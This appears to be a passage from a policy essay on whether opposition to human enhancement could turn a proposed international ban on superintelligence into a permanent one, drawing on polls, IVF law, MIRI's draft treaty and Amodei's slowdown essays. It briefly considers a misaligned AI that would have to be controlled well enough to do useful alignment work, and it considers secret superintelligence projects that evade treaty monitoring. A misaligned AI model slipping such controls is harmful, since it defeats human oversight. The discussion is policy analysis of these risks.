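Republicans elsewhere hurried to support IVF too. Donald Trump promised to make it cheaper, and as president he announced a deal on the price of fertility drugs in October 2025. They supported IVF because it is common and widely accepted. Undark reports that about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of the total, followed IVF. In May 2024 Gallup found that 82 per cent of 1,024 American adults considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 per cent thought the same about destroying leftover embryos. Many people evidently dislike the destruction of embryos but still want IVF clinics to stay open.

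People can also get around local restrictions by going to other jurisdictions. Louisiana has forbidden the intentional destruction of viable IVF embryos since 1986, and its clinics have commonly stored spare embryos in other states.

The reaction to the Alabama court's ruling does not show that Americans would defend selection for IQ. A state could forbid laboratories to report predictions about intelligence without restricting IVF. Companies would probably challenge such a law on free speech grounds, but it would threaten far fewer families than the ruling did.

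Italy's experience suggests that a narrow restriction can survive after a broad one fails. A 2004 law, strongly supported by the Catholic Church, limited clinics to three embryos at a time, required them to transfer all three and banned embryo selection. When reformers forced a referendum in 2005, the bishops urged Catholics to stay at home, and turnout was only about a quarter, well short of the half needed for the vote to count. Courts then dismantled much of the law. The Constitutional Court removed the three-embryo limit in 2009 and allowed fertile couples to test embryos for serious genetic disease in 2015, but selecting embryos for intelligence remained illegal.

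Limits on embryo selection can be hard to enforce. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. But in December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that couples were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking. A government can stop its own clinics from scoring embryos, but it would find it very difficult to stop a couple from telling the clinic which embryo to transfer first.

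### What the public thinks

Most people in most countries disapprove of editing babies to make them more intelligent, but fewer object when asked about selecting embryos or about what they would do themselves. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and from two academic surveys about embryo selection, one by Michelle Meyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) and one by Rémy Furrer and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2024).

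| Survey | People questioned | What they considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2016 | 4,726 American adults, March | A brain implant that would much improve a healthy person's mental abilities | 32% would want it, 66% would not |
| Pew, 2018 | 2,537 American adults, April–May | Changing a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent | 19% called it appropriate, 80% said it took technology too far |
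| Pew, 2020 | Adults in 20 countries, October 2019–March 2020 | The same use of gene editing | In the median country, 14% called it appropriate, 82% a misuse of technology |
| Pew, 2022 | 10,260 American adults, November 2021 | Widespread use of brain chips to process information faster and more accurately | 13% expected it to be good for society, 56% bad |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2023 | 6,823 American adults | Free embryo screening, for someone already using IVF, to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college | 38% were willing |
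| Furrer and colleagues, 2024 | 1,435 American adults, 2023 | Embryo screening for behavioural traits | 36% approved |

In India, 64 per cent of respondents told Pew that editing for intelligence was appropriate, far above the median. Indian opinion matters a good deal to a premise that requires opponents to win everywhere, because the country has more than a billion people and a large scientific workforce.

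Highly religious Americans are more likely to object to enhancement. In 2016, 64 per cent of them told Pew that editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of disease meddled with nature and crossed a line, and 65 per cent said the same of brain implants. Less religious people were much less likely to agree. In 2018, 46 per cent of highly religious Americans considered it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the lifetime risk of serious disease, compared with 73 per cent of those with low religious commitment. However, opposition to enhancing intelligence was so widespread that it must have included many less religious people.

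The wording of such questions affects the answers. In Pew's survey of twenty countries, majorities in all twenty supported editing for serious disease, and Berry used these figures to suggest that the public already supports it. But Undark points out that majorities in sixteen of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, though nobody could develop the treatment without the research. Meyer's respondents considered a free service for people already having IVF, which removes most of the cost and discomfort. None of the questions in the table mentioned extinction or AI, so the answers do not show how people would react to enhancing a few volunteers to make superintelligence safe.

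Polls also show strong support for prohibiting superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 69 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters agreed in February 2026 that its development should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably, with strong public support". Only 9 per cent disagreed. The pollsters questioned people online, weighted the results to match the electorate and reported a margin of error of 4.7 points. The institute campaigns for this policy, and the statement respondents rated gave no argument against it, which probably increased agreement. An earlier poll for the institute, of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. That figure combines the two answers, so it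 does not show how many people wanted a permanent ban rather than a delay.

No published survey appears to have measured the same people's views on both human enhancement and a ban on superintelligence. Pew came closest in November 2021, when it covered AI and human enhancement in one study, but it did not ask about banning superintelligence. It found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

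The separate results still imply a minimum overlap. If 69 per cent of a population would prohibit superintelligence and 80 per cent think editing for intelligence goes too far, at least 49 per cent must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 149 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since the real figures come from different samples eight years apart. It nevertheless suggests that the typical American who supports a halt also dislikes the strongest enhancement methods for ending it, though MIRI's donors may think differently.

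Public opposition does not always lead to a ban. Almost everybody opposed cloning babies in 2002, but Congress still failed to ban it. Most people rarely think about embryo editing, so a few determined investors or bishops may have more influence than a large majority that will never vote on it.

### Which methods opponents could stop

Opponents can most easily block the methods that the enhancement plan most needs. Embryo selection, the hardest method to stop in the United States, would add only a few IQ points. Germline editing might eventually add far more, but most countries with a policy on it forbid it.

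| Method | In the United States | In countries bound by the Oviedo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for IQ | Legal and on sale | No treaty rule, but many national laws allow testing only for serious disease |
| Germline editing | The budget rider prevents trials | Article 13 forbids it |
| Repeated selection in cultured cells | Would need FDA permission, and the rider might apply | Unclear, since Article 13 covers only modification |
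| Gene therapy to enhance adults | Needs FDA permission | Article 13 forbids it |
| Drugs and implants for adults | Doctors may use some approved products on healthy people | No treaty rule, but national medical regulations apply |

Repeated selection in cultured cells is the most uncertain case. Its developers could argue that they had only sorted natural DNA, so the embryo contained no "heritable genetic modification". The FDA might disagree, particularly if the process had altered the chromosomes. Either way, the developers would have to convince the agency that eggs or sperm from months of laboratory breeding could produce healthy babies. Opponents would also have years to notice any gap in the law, which Congress could close with a new rider.

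Adult augmentation is much harder to control. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one condition, American doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, and some healthy people already take the narcolepsy drug modafinil to concentrate. A brain implant that restored memory after a stroke would be harder to get without a medical reason, because it requires surgery. Yet few politicians would want to ban the implant for stroke patients just to stop healthy people from using it. Many of the religious texts that condemn genetic enhancement do not mention such devices, so opponents might also have trouble persuading their own side.

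The second premise of the permanent-ban argument, taken literally, is therefore probably false. But opponents, with help from cautious scientists, could quite plausibly keep powerful germline techniques out of America and most of Europe for several decades. That would block enhancement if adult methods remained weak and no other country produced the researchers.

Most of the people blocking enhancement are not members of the halt movement. Congress first passed the rider in December 2015, almost ten years before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and Article 13 is older. The ten-year moratorium came from gene-therapy organisations, and the licence restrictions came from a research institute. The Center for Genetics and Society, one of the most persistent opponents of heritable editing, is not among the organisations that the Future of Life Institute lists as endorsing *The Pro-Human AI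 Declaration*.

There is some overlap, since the endorsers include *The New Atlantis*, a journal that has published criticism of genetic engineering for more than twenty years, and Ryan Anderson, whose Ethics and Public Policy Center founded it. Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore lead organisations whose members would probably support the rider if asked. To use this influence, they would only have to ask Congress to copy two sentences from last year's bill.

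## Whether blocking enhancement would make the ban permanent

Stopping human enhancement everywhere would make the ban on superintelligence permanent only if nothing else could end the ban. The first premise of the permanent-ban argument is that nothing else could. Whether that premise is true depends on what the movement needs enhancement for.

### Three versions of the condition

Enhancement could be a legal requirement for ending the halt, the only practical way to end it, or one way among several.

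In the legal version, a treaty would forbid superintelligence until enhanced researchers had approved a design. If nobody could produce such researchers, the ban would be permanent unless governments rewrote the treaty.

In the practical version, the treaty would not mention enhancement and might require only a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, but unenhanced scientists would never be able to solve alignment. Blocking enhancement would again make the ban permanent, as long as scientists did not claim to know more than they did. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with alchemy has reason to doubt that scientists would be so careful. They might agree on a solution that was wrong, and governments might then lift the ban in good faith and get everyone killed.

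If enhancement is only one way among several, blocking it makes a permanent ban more likely but does not guarantee one.

### What the proposals require

No group in the movement is known to have proposed the legal version. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the practical version, particularly in the 2024 footnote where they said they wanted enhancement to come before any technical attempt at alignment. But in the later If Anyone Builds It supplement, they treat enhancement as only one of several paths. They don't name the others there, which makes the claim less reassuring. Still, the supplement fits the third version better than the second.

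MIRI's technical governance team, a separate group within the institute, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, suggest four conditions that governments might set for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving problems in their field.
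- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against the misuse and spread of AI.
- A cautious, globally monitored project exists to do the work.

None of these mentions enhancement. They leave the details open and add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

These conditions are suggestions in the accompanying report. The draft treaty's articles on revision and duration contain a procedure for ending the ban but no test of when to end it. The treaty has no expiry date, and its first article forbids superintelligence "by any means". It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which would include a perfectly aligned AI that would never do so. Building even a safe superintelligence would therefore seem to require an amendment.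 Amendments need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, is less committed to ever ending the ban. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he wants governments to prevent both superintelligence and AI that matches top human ability while acting autonomously across many fields. He allows that people may later choose to build a controllable version, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He asks only that they first gain a deep scientific understanding of AI and hold an inclusive global discussion.

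Aguirre would be unlikely to make enhancement a condition, since some of his precedents for a halt are also precedents for blocking enhancement. To show that humanity can decline to develop a technology, he lists cases in which he believes it has done so, including "the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics". He also notes that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible.

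Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, used a similar example in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that tens of thousands of people could do germline engineering, but a strong taboo prevents most of them from trying. He was explaining how a ban on AI could survive without a police state, and did not say whether he wanted the taboo to last. If it lasts, it will obstruct the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most promising.

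### Decades of ordinary research

The simplest alternative is for unenhanced people to keep working on alignment during the halt. Very few people have ever worked on it, and a government that took the problem seriously could train thousands more. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give as a reason for wanting better scientists that scientists often cling to their theories, so that science is said to advance "one funeral at a time". A halt of several decades would also help with this, because it would give younger scientists time to replace older ones.

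The main objection is Soares's point that a method can work on weak AIs and still fail on the first one able to take over the world. The record of success that Scher and colleagues propose would make that failure less likely but could not rule it out.

The treaty would also limit what researchers could study by forbidding anyone to train a new AI using more than 10²⁴ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Researchers could still examine existing models, but they could not legally train another with that much computation.

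It is also unclear whether they would have several decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a dangerous AI that would take 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10²¹ in ten years, which is below the level at which the treaty's inspectors would monitor the work. The draft treaty restricts research into algorithms for this reason, but some ideas can be worked out on a blackboard. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that such an agreement would not work for fifty years, and spoke of holding the frontier for "something like 10 or 20 years".

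### Different designs

Another possibility is to build AI that is easier to understand. Aguirre sees the worst danger in systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and great intelligence. He would let companies build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these or remains under strict human control. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does one task very well but doesn't act on its own. Several such tools, combined so that people could follow each step, might do much of what people want from a superintelligence.

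Tools are more a substitute for superintelligence than a way of reaching it. Aguirre thinks humanity would "lose surprisingly little" by settling for them, although he admits that cures for many diseases would take longer. If he is right, tools would make a permanent ban easier to live with, and fewer people would care whether it ever ended.

Aguirre also discusses a method that could allow the ban to end. Bengio and others have explored writing AI programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs have certain properties, such as always allowing a human to shut them down. A simple program can check a proof line by line even if no human could have found it. This would partly answer the complaint that ordinary people cannot recognise a correct solution to alignment.

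However, a proof shows only that a program meets a specification. Mathematicians can define alphabetical order exactly, but nobody knows how to specify exactly what it means for humanity to remain in control. The method currently works for short programs with simple properties, and Aguirre calls the larger project very ambitious.

A strict halt might also prevent people from trying new designs. Scher and colleagues worry that alternatives to current methods would need much less computation, so inspectors who count chips would miss them. They propose extending the research restrictions to any approach that seems likely to produce superintelligence. The treaty might therefore forbid an inventor from developing a promising and safer design.

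### Limited help from AI

The ban could also end if AI helped to solve alignment, as Joe Carlsmith hopes. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". An AI of roughly human ability might not solve the problem quickly, and a more capable one would be more dangerous. The AI would also have to be either aligned already or controlled well enough to do useful work despite being misaligned, and it would be hard to be confident of either.

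These are good reasons not to race ahead in the hope that AI will fix everything in time. They are weaker reasons not to use AI during a halt, when nobody needs a quick answer. A halt would still exclude the most useful assistants, since Scher and colleagues want it to begin before any AI can automate AI research. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, the treaty's technical body could authorise specialised training for narrow safety or medical purposes. It might approve a system that only searched for mathematical proofs.

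How much AI could help also depends on when the halt begins. If governments imposed it in 2030 instead of 2027, researchers would probably have more capable AI assistants, and would have more reason to fear them.

None of these routes is clearly promising. But the premise that only enhancement can end the halt is true only if all of them fail, alone and in combination, for as long as the halt lasts. AI tools might find the proofs that a new design requires, for example, and two generations of ordinary researchers might work out what to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that everything short of enhancement could fail, but they do not claim to know that it will.

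### The public's veto

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting the ban, and solving alignment would satisfy only one of them. The other is strong public support. People who oppose enhancement could therefore lose the dispute over enhancement and still prevent superintelligence.

If a hundred enhanced researchers published a design for superintelligence in 2075, and other scientists agreed that it was safe, a Southern Baptist could accept their conclusion and still vote against building it. She might not want a machine to make the most important decisions on Earth. Johnnie Moore's complaint that superintelligence is completely unnecessary would also apply to a safe one, and neither objection depends on opposing the enhancement of embryos.

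Some people might also reject the design because of where it came from. A Catholic who regarded the researchers' births as the result of a grave injustice might not want to benefit from their work. But in December 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith told Catholics they could accept Covid-19 vaccines whose makers had used cell lines from aborted foetuses, if no other vaccine was available. Those vaccines were a response to an emergency, though, and a society living safely under a halt would not face one.

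MIRI could therefore lose more than enhancement itself in a bitter fight over it. Even if MIRI defeated the churches over embryo editing in the 2030s, it would need many of the same voters to approve superintelligence a few decades later. Opponents of superintelligence do not have to police every fertility clinic in the world if they can persuade enough people to reject it.

Public refusal might not be permanent. Leon Kass and others objected to IVF before the first IVF birth in 1978, and by 2024 more than four in five Americans considered it morally acceptable. But Americans changed their minds after seeing healthy children, and nobody could offer voters a harmless trial of superintelligence.

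It is also unclear how the public's veto would work, because the statement does not define strong support. If it meant a two-thirds majority in a referendum, slightly more than a third of voters could keep the ban. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments could amend the ban without holding a vote. An American president would have to consider the next election, but China's leaders do not face competitive elections.

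### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation illustrates how much blocking enhancement might matter. Its probabilities are all invented, and it assumes the halt lasts long enough for each route to succeed or fail.

Suppose enhancement has a 0.4 chance of producing a safe design, all other routes together have a 0.3 chance, and the two are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.58. If opponents block enhancement completely, the chance of an exit from the ban falls to 0.30, which is roughly half what it was but not zero.

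The public must then consent. If the chance of consent is 0.5 whichever route succeeds, the chance that the halt ends as intended is 0.29 if enhancement is not blocked and 0.15 if it is. On these figures, the ban would probably be permanent even if nobody blocked enhancement.

The two routes are probably not independent, because both depend on how difficult alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly tractable or very hard. If it is fairly tractable, enhancement succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other routes with probability 0.6. If it is very hard, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the probability that at least one route succeeds is now 0.49. The table includes this case and several more extreme ones.

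| How the routes are related | Chance of a safe design | Chance if opponents block enhancement | The same two chances after a 0.5 chance of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.29 and 0.15 |
| Both depend on how hard alignment is | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| Other routes succeed only if enhancement would too | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| The two never succeed together | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 and 0.15 |
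| No other route exists | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 and 0 |

The last row represents the legal and practical versions of the condition, and it is the only row in which blocking enhancement guarantees a permanent ban. Apart from any effect on public opinion, blocking enhancement does the least damage when ordinary researchers would succeed only in cases where enhanced researchers would have succeeded too.

Consent may also depend on who produced the design. If the public would accept a design from ordinary researchers with probability 0.6, but one that only enhanced researchers could produce with probability 0.3, then the chance of an intended exit is about 0.26 if enhancement is allowed and 0.18 if it is blocked. The more the public distrusts enhanced researchers, the less blocking enhancement lowers that chance.

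Finally, opponents may fail to block enhancement. If an attempted block has an even chance of working, the chance of a safe design in the independent case is 0.44, midway between 0.58 and 0.30. This is probably closer to the real situation than 0.30, because a complete block would have to cover many countries and techniques.

### Who would mind

Émile Torres and Stop AI want a permanent ban, so they would consider it a success if no way to end the ban remained. Many bioconservatives would presumably be content too, because someone who thinks that human limits are part of what makes life worthwhile loses little if neither people nor machines ever greatly exceed them.

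MIRI's leaders would consider a permanent ban a serious loss. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that building a superintelligence humanity could steer would be the greatest thing humanity could do for its future. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could prevent superintelligence for ever, and said he would not aim for that future.

Aguirre would mind much less. He argues that waiting has an enormous advantage over rushing, because humanity can build superintelligence once it is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This is true only if the wait is short. At the current rate, roughly two billion people would die of causes related to old age during a fifty-year halt, including any whom superintelligence could have saved. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can accept these deaths more easily than someone with a sick parent.

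A permanent ban would therefore divide the movement along nearly the same line as enhancement does. David Wood's foundation hopes to extend healthy life without superintelligence, so a transhumanist who shared that hope might tolerate a permanent ban fairly well if the work succeeded. An evangelical who expected safe AI to cure her child's disease might be unwilling to accept a permanent ban.

### Whether a ban without an agreed exit would last

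A treaty can survive without an exit condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, and the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons extended it indefinitely in 1995. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, an earlier version of MIRI's treaty, likewise set no end date. A treaty like MIRI's continues unless somebody acts to end it, unlike the American rider against edited embryos, which lapses unless Congress renews it.

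Treaties of unlimited duration can still end. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which limited missiles, in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia later abandoned it too. Under MIRI's draft, a country could withdraw with a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. A country that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could attack it if it began work on superintelligence. These penalties might restrain a small country, but other countries seem much less likely to impose them on the United States or China.

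If the chance that neither of them withdraws is 98 per cent each year, another invented figure, the treaty would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If enhancement took fifty years and had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that it succeeded while the treaty was still in force would be about 15 per cent, even with no opposition from bioconservatives.

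Not specifying how the ban could end would help the treaty at first, because people who want superintelligence later and people who never want it could support the same text. If governments named human enhancement as the way to end the ban, they would lose many religious supporters, and if they made the ban permanent, they would lose MIRI. As time passed, though, the lack of an agreed way to end the ban could harm the treaty.

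But supporters who are waiting for the halt to end will eventually want to know whether it will. *An International Agreement* provides for a review conference every three years, so a fifty-year halt would include sixteen. At the first few, delegates could reasonably say that research had barely begun. By the tenth, if enhancement was illegal everywhere and ordinary research had stalled, a government that wanted superintelligence would have little reason to expect the treaty ever to permit it. It could ask for weaker conditions, withdraw, or start a secret project.

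Scher and colleagues foresee part of this problem. They write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A leader who thought a rival was about to succeed might abandon the agreement, even if nobody had solved alignment.

If enhancement is blocked, the halt might collapse before anyone is ready, rather than become permanent. That would be worse than a permanent ban by the standards of almost everyone in the movement, including those who blocked enhancement. Bioconservatives who support the halt therefore have a reason to want some other way out of the ban to succeed, or at least to make life under it good enough that few governments want to leave. Aguirre's tools could help with that, but he expects limits on computation to become harder to maintain as hardware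 gets cheaper.

Better monitoring and a strong taboo might still preserve the ban for a very long time. Few supporters of the halt want to depend on them forever, and MIRI describes its treaty as a way to gain "breathing room" for research into safe designs.

### Decades, or a year or two

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is asking for much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with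 authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes a slowdown would greatly reduce the danger if it gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability, and if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He does not mean a halt, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him explaining that companies would continue to train models. It also reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay.

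Such a plan does not involve enhancement. If a couple had selected an embryo for intelligence on the day the essay appeared, the child would be little more than a year old two years later. A treatment for adults could work faster, but nobody knows how to make one. On Amodei's timetable, therefore, bioconservatives would not affect superintelligence by blocking enhancement.

He is optimistic because he expects progress from ordinary research and help from AI, two of the ways to end a halt already discussed. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, a decades-long halt would give ordinary researchers far more time than they needed, and the premise that only enhancement can end it would be false. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, however, two more years of study would mostly make researchers more confident in methods that do not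 work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the risk as constant, but it does not address MIRI's argument that nobody yet knows what sufficient care would consist of.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, takes a position between the two in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He writes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate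 one. He quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Even a slowdown as long as Lifland wants might be too short for enhancement to matter. After ten years, a child genetically selected in 2026 would still be at primary school. Bioconservatives could therefore support his proposal, or Amodei's, without worrying that it would give such children time to become researchers. That would be a concern only if the halt lasted for a generation.
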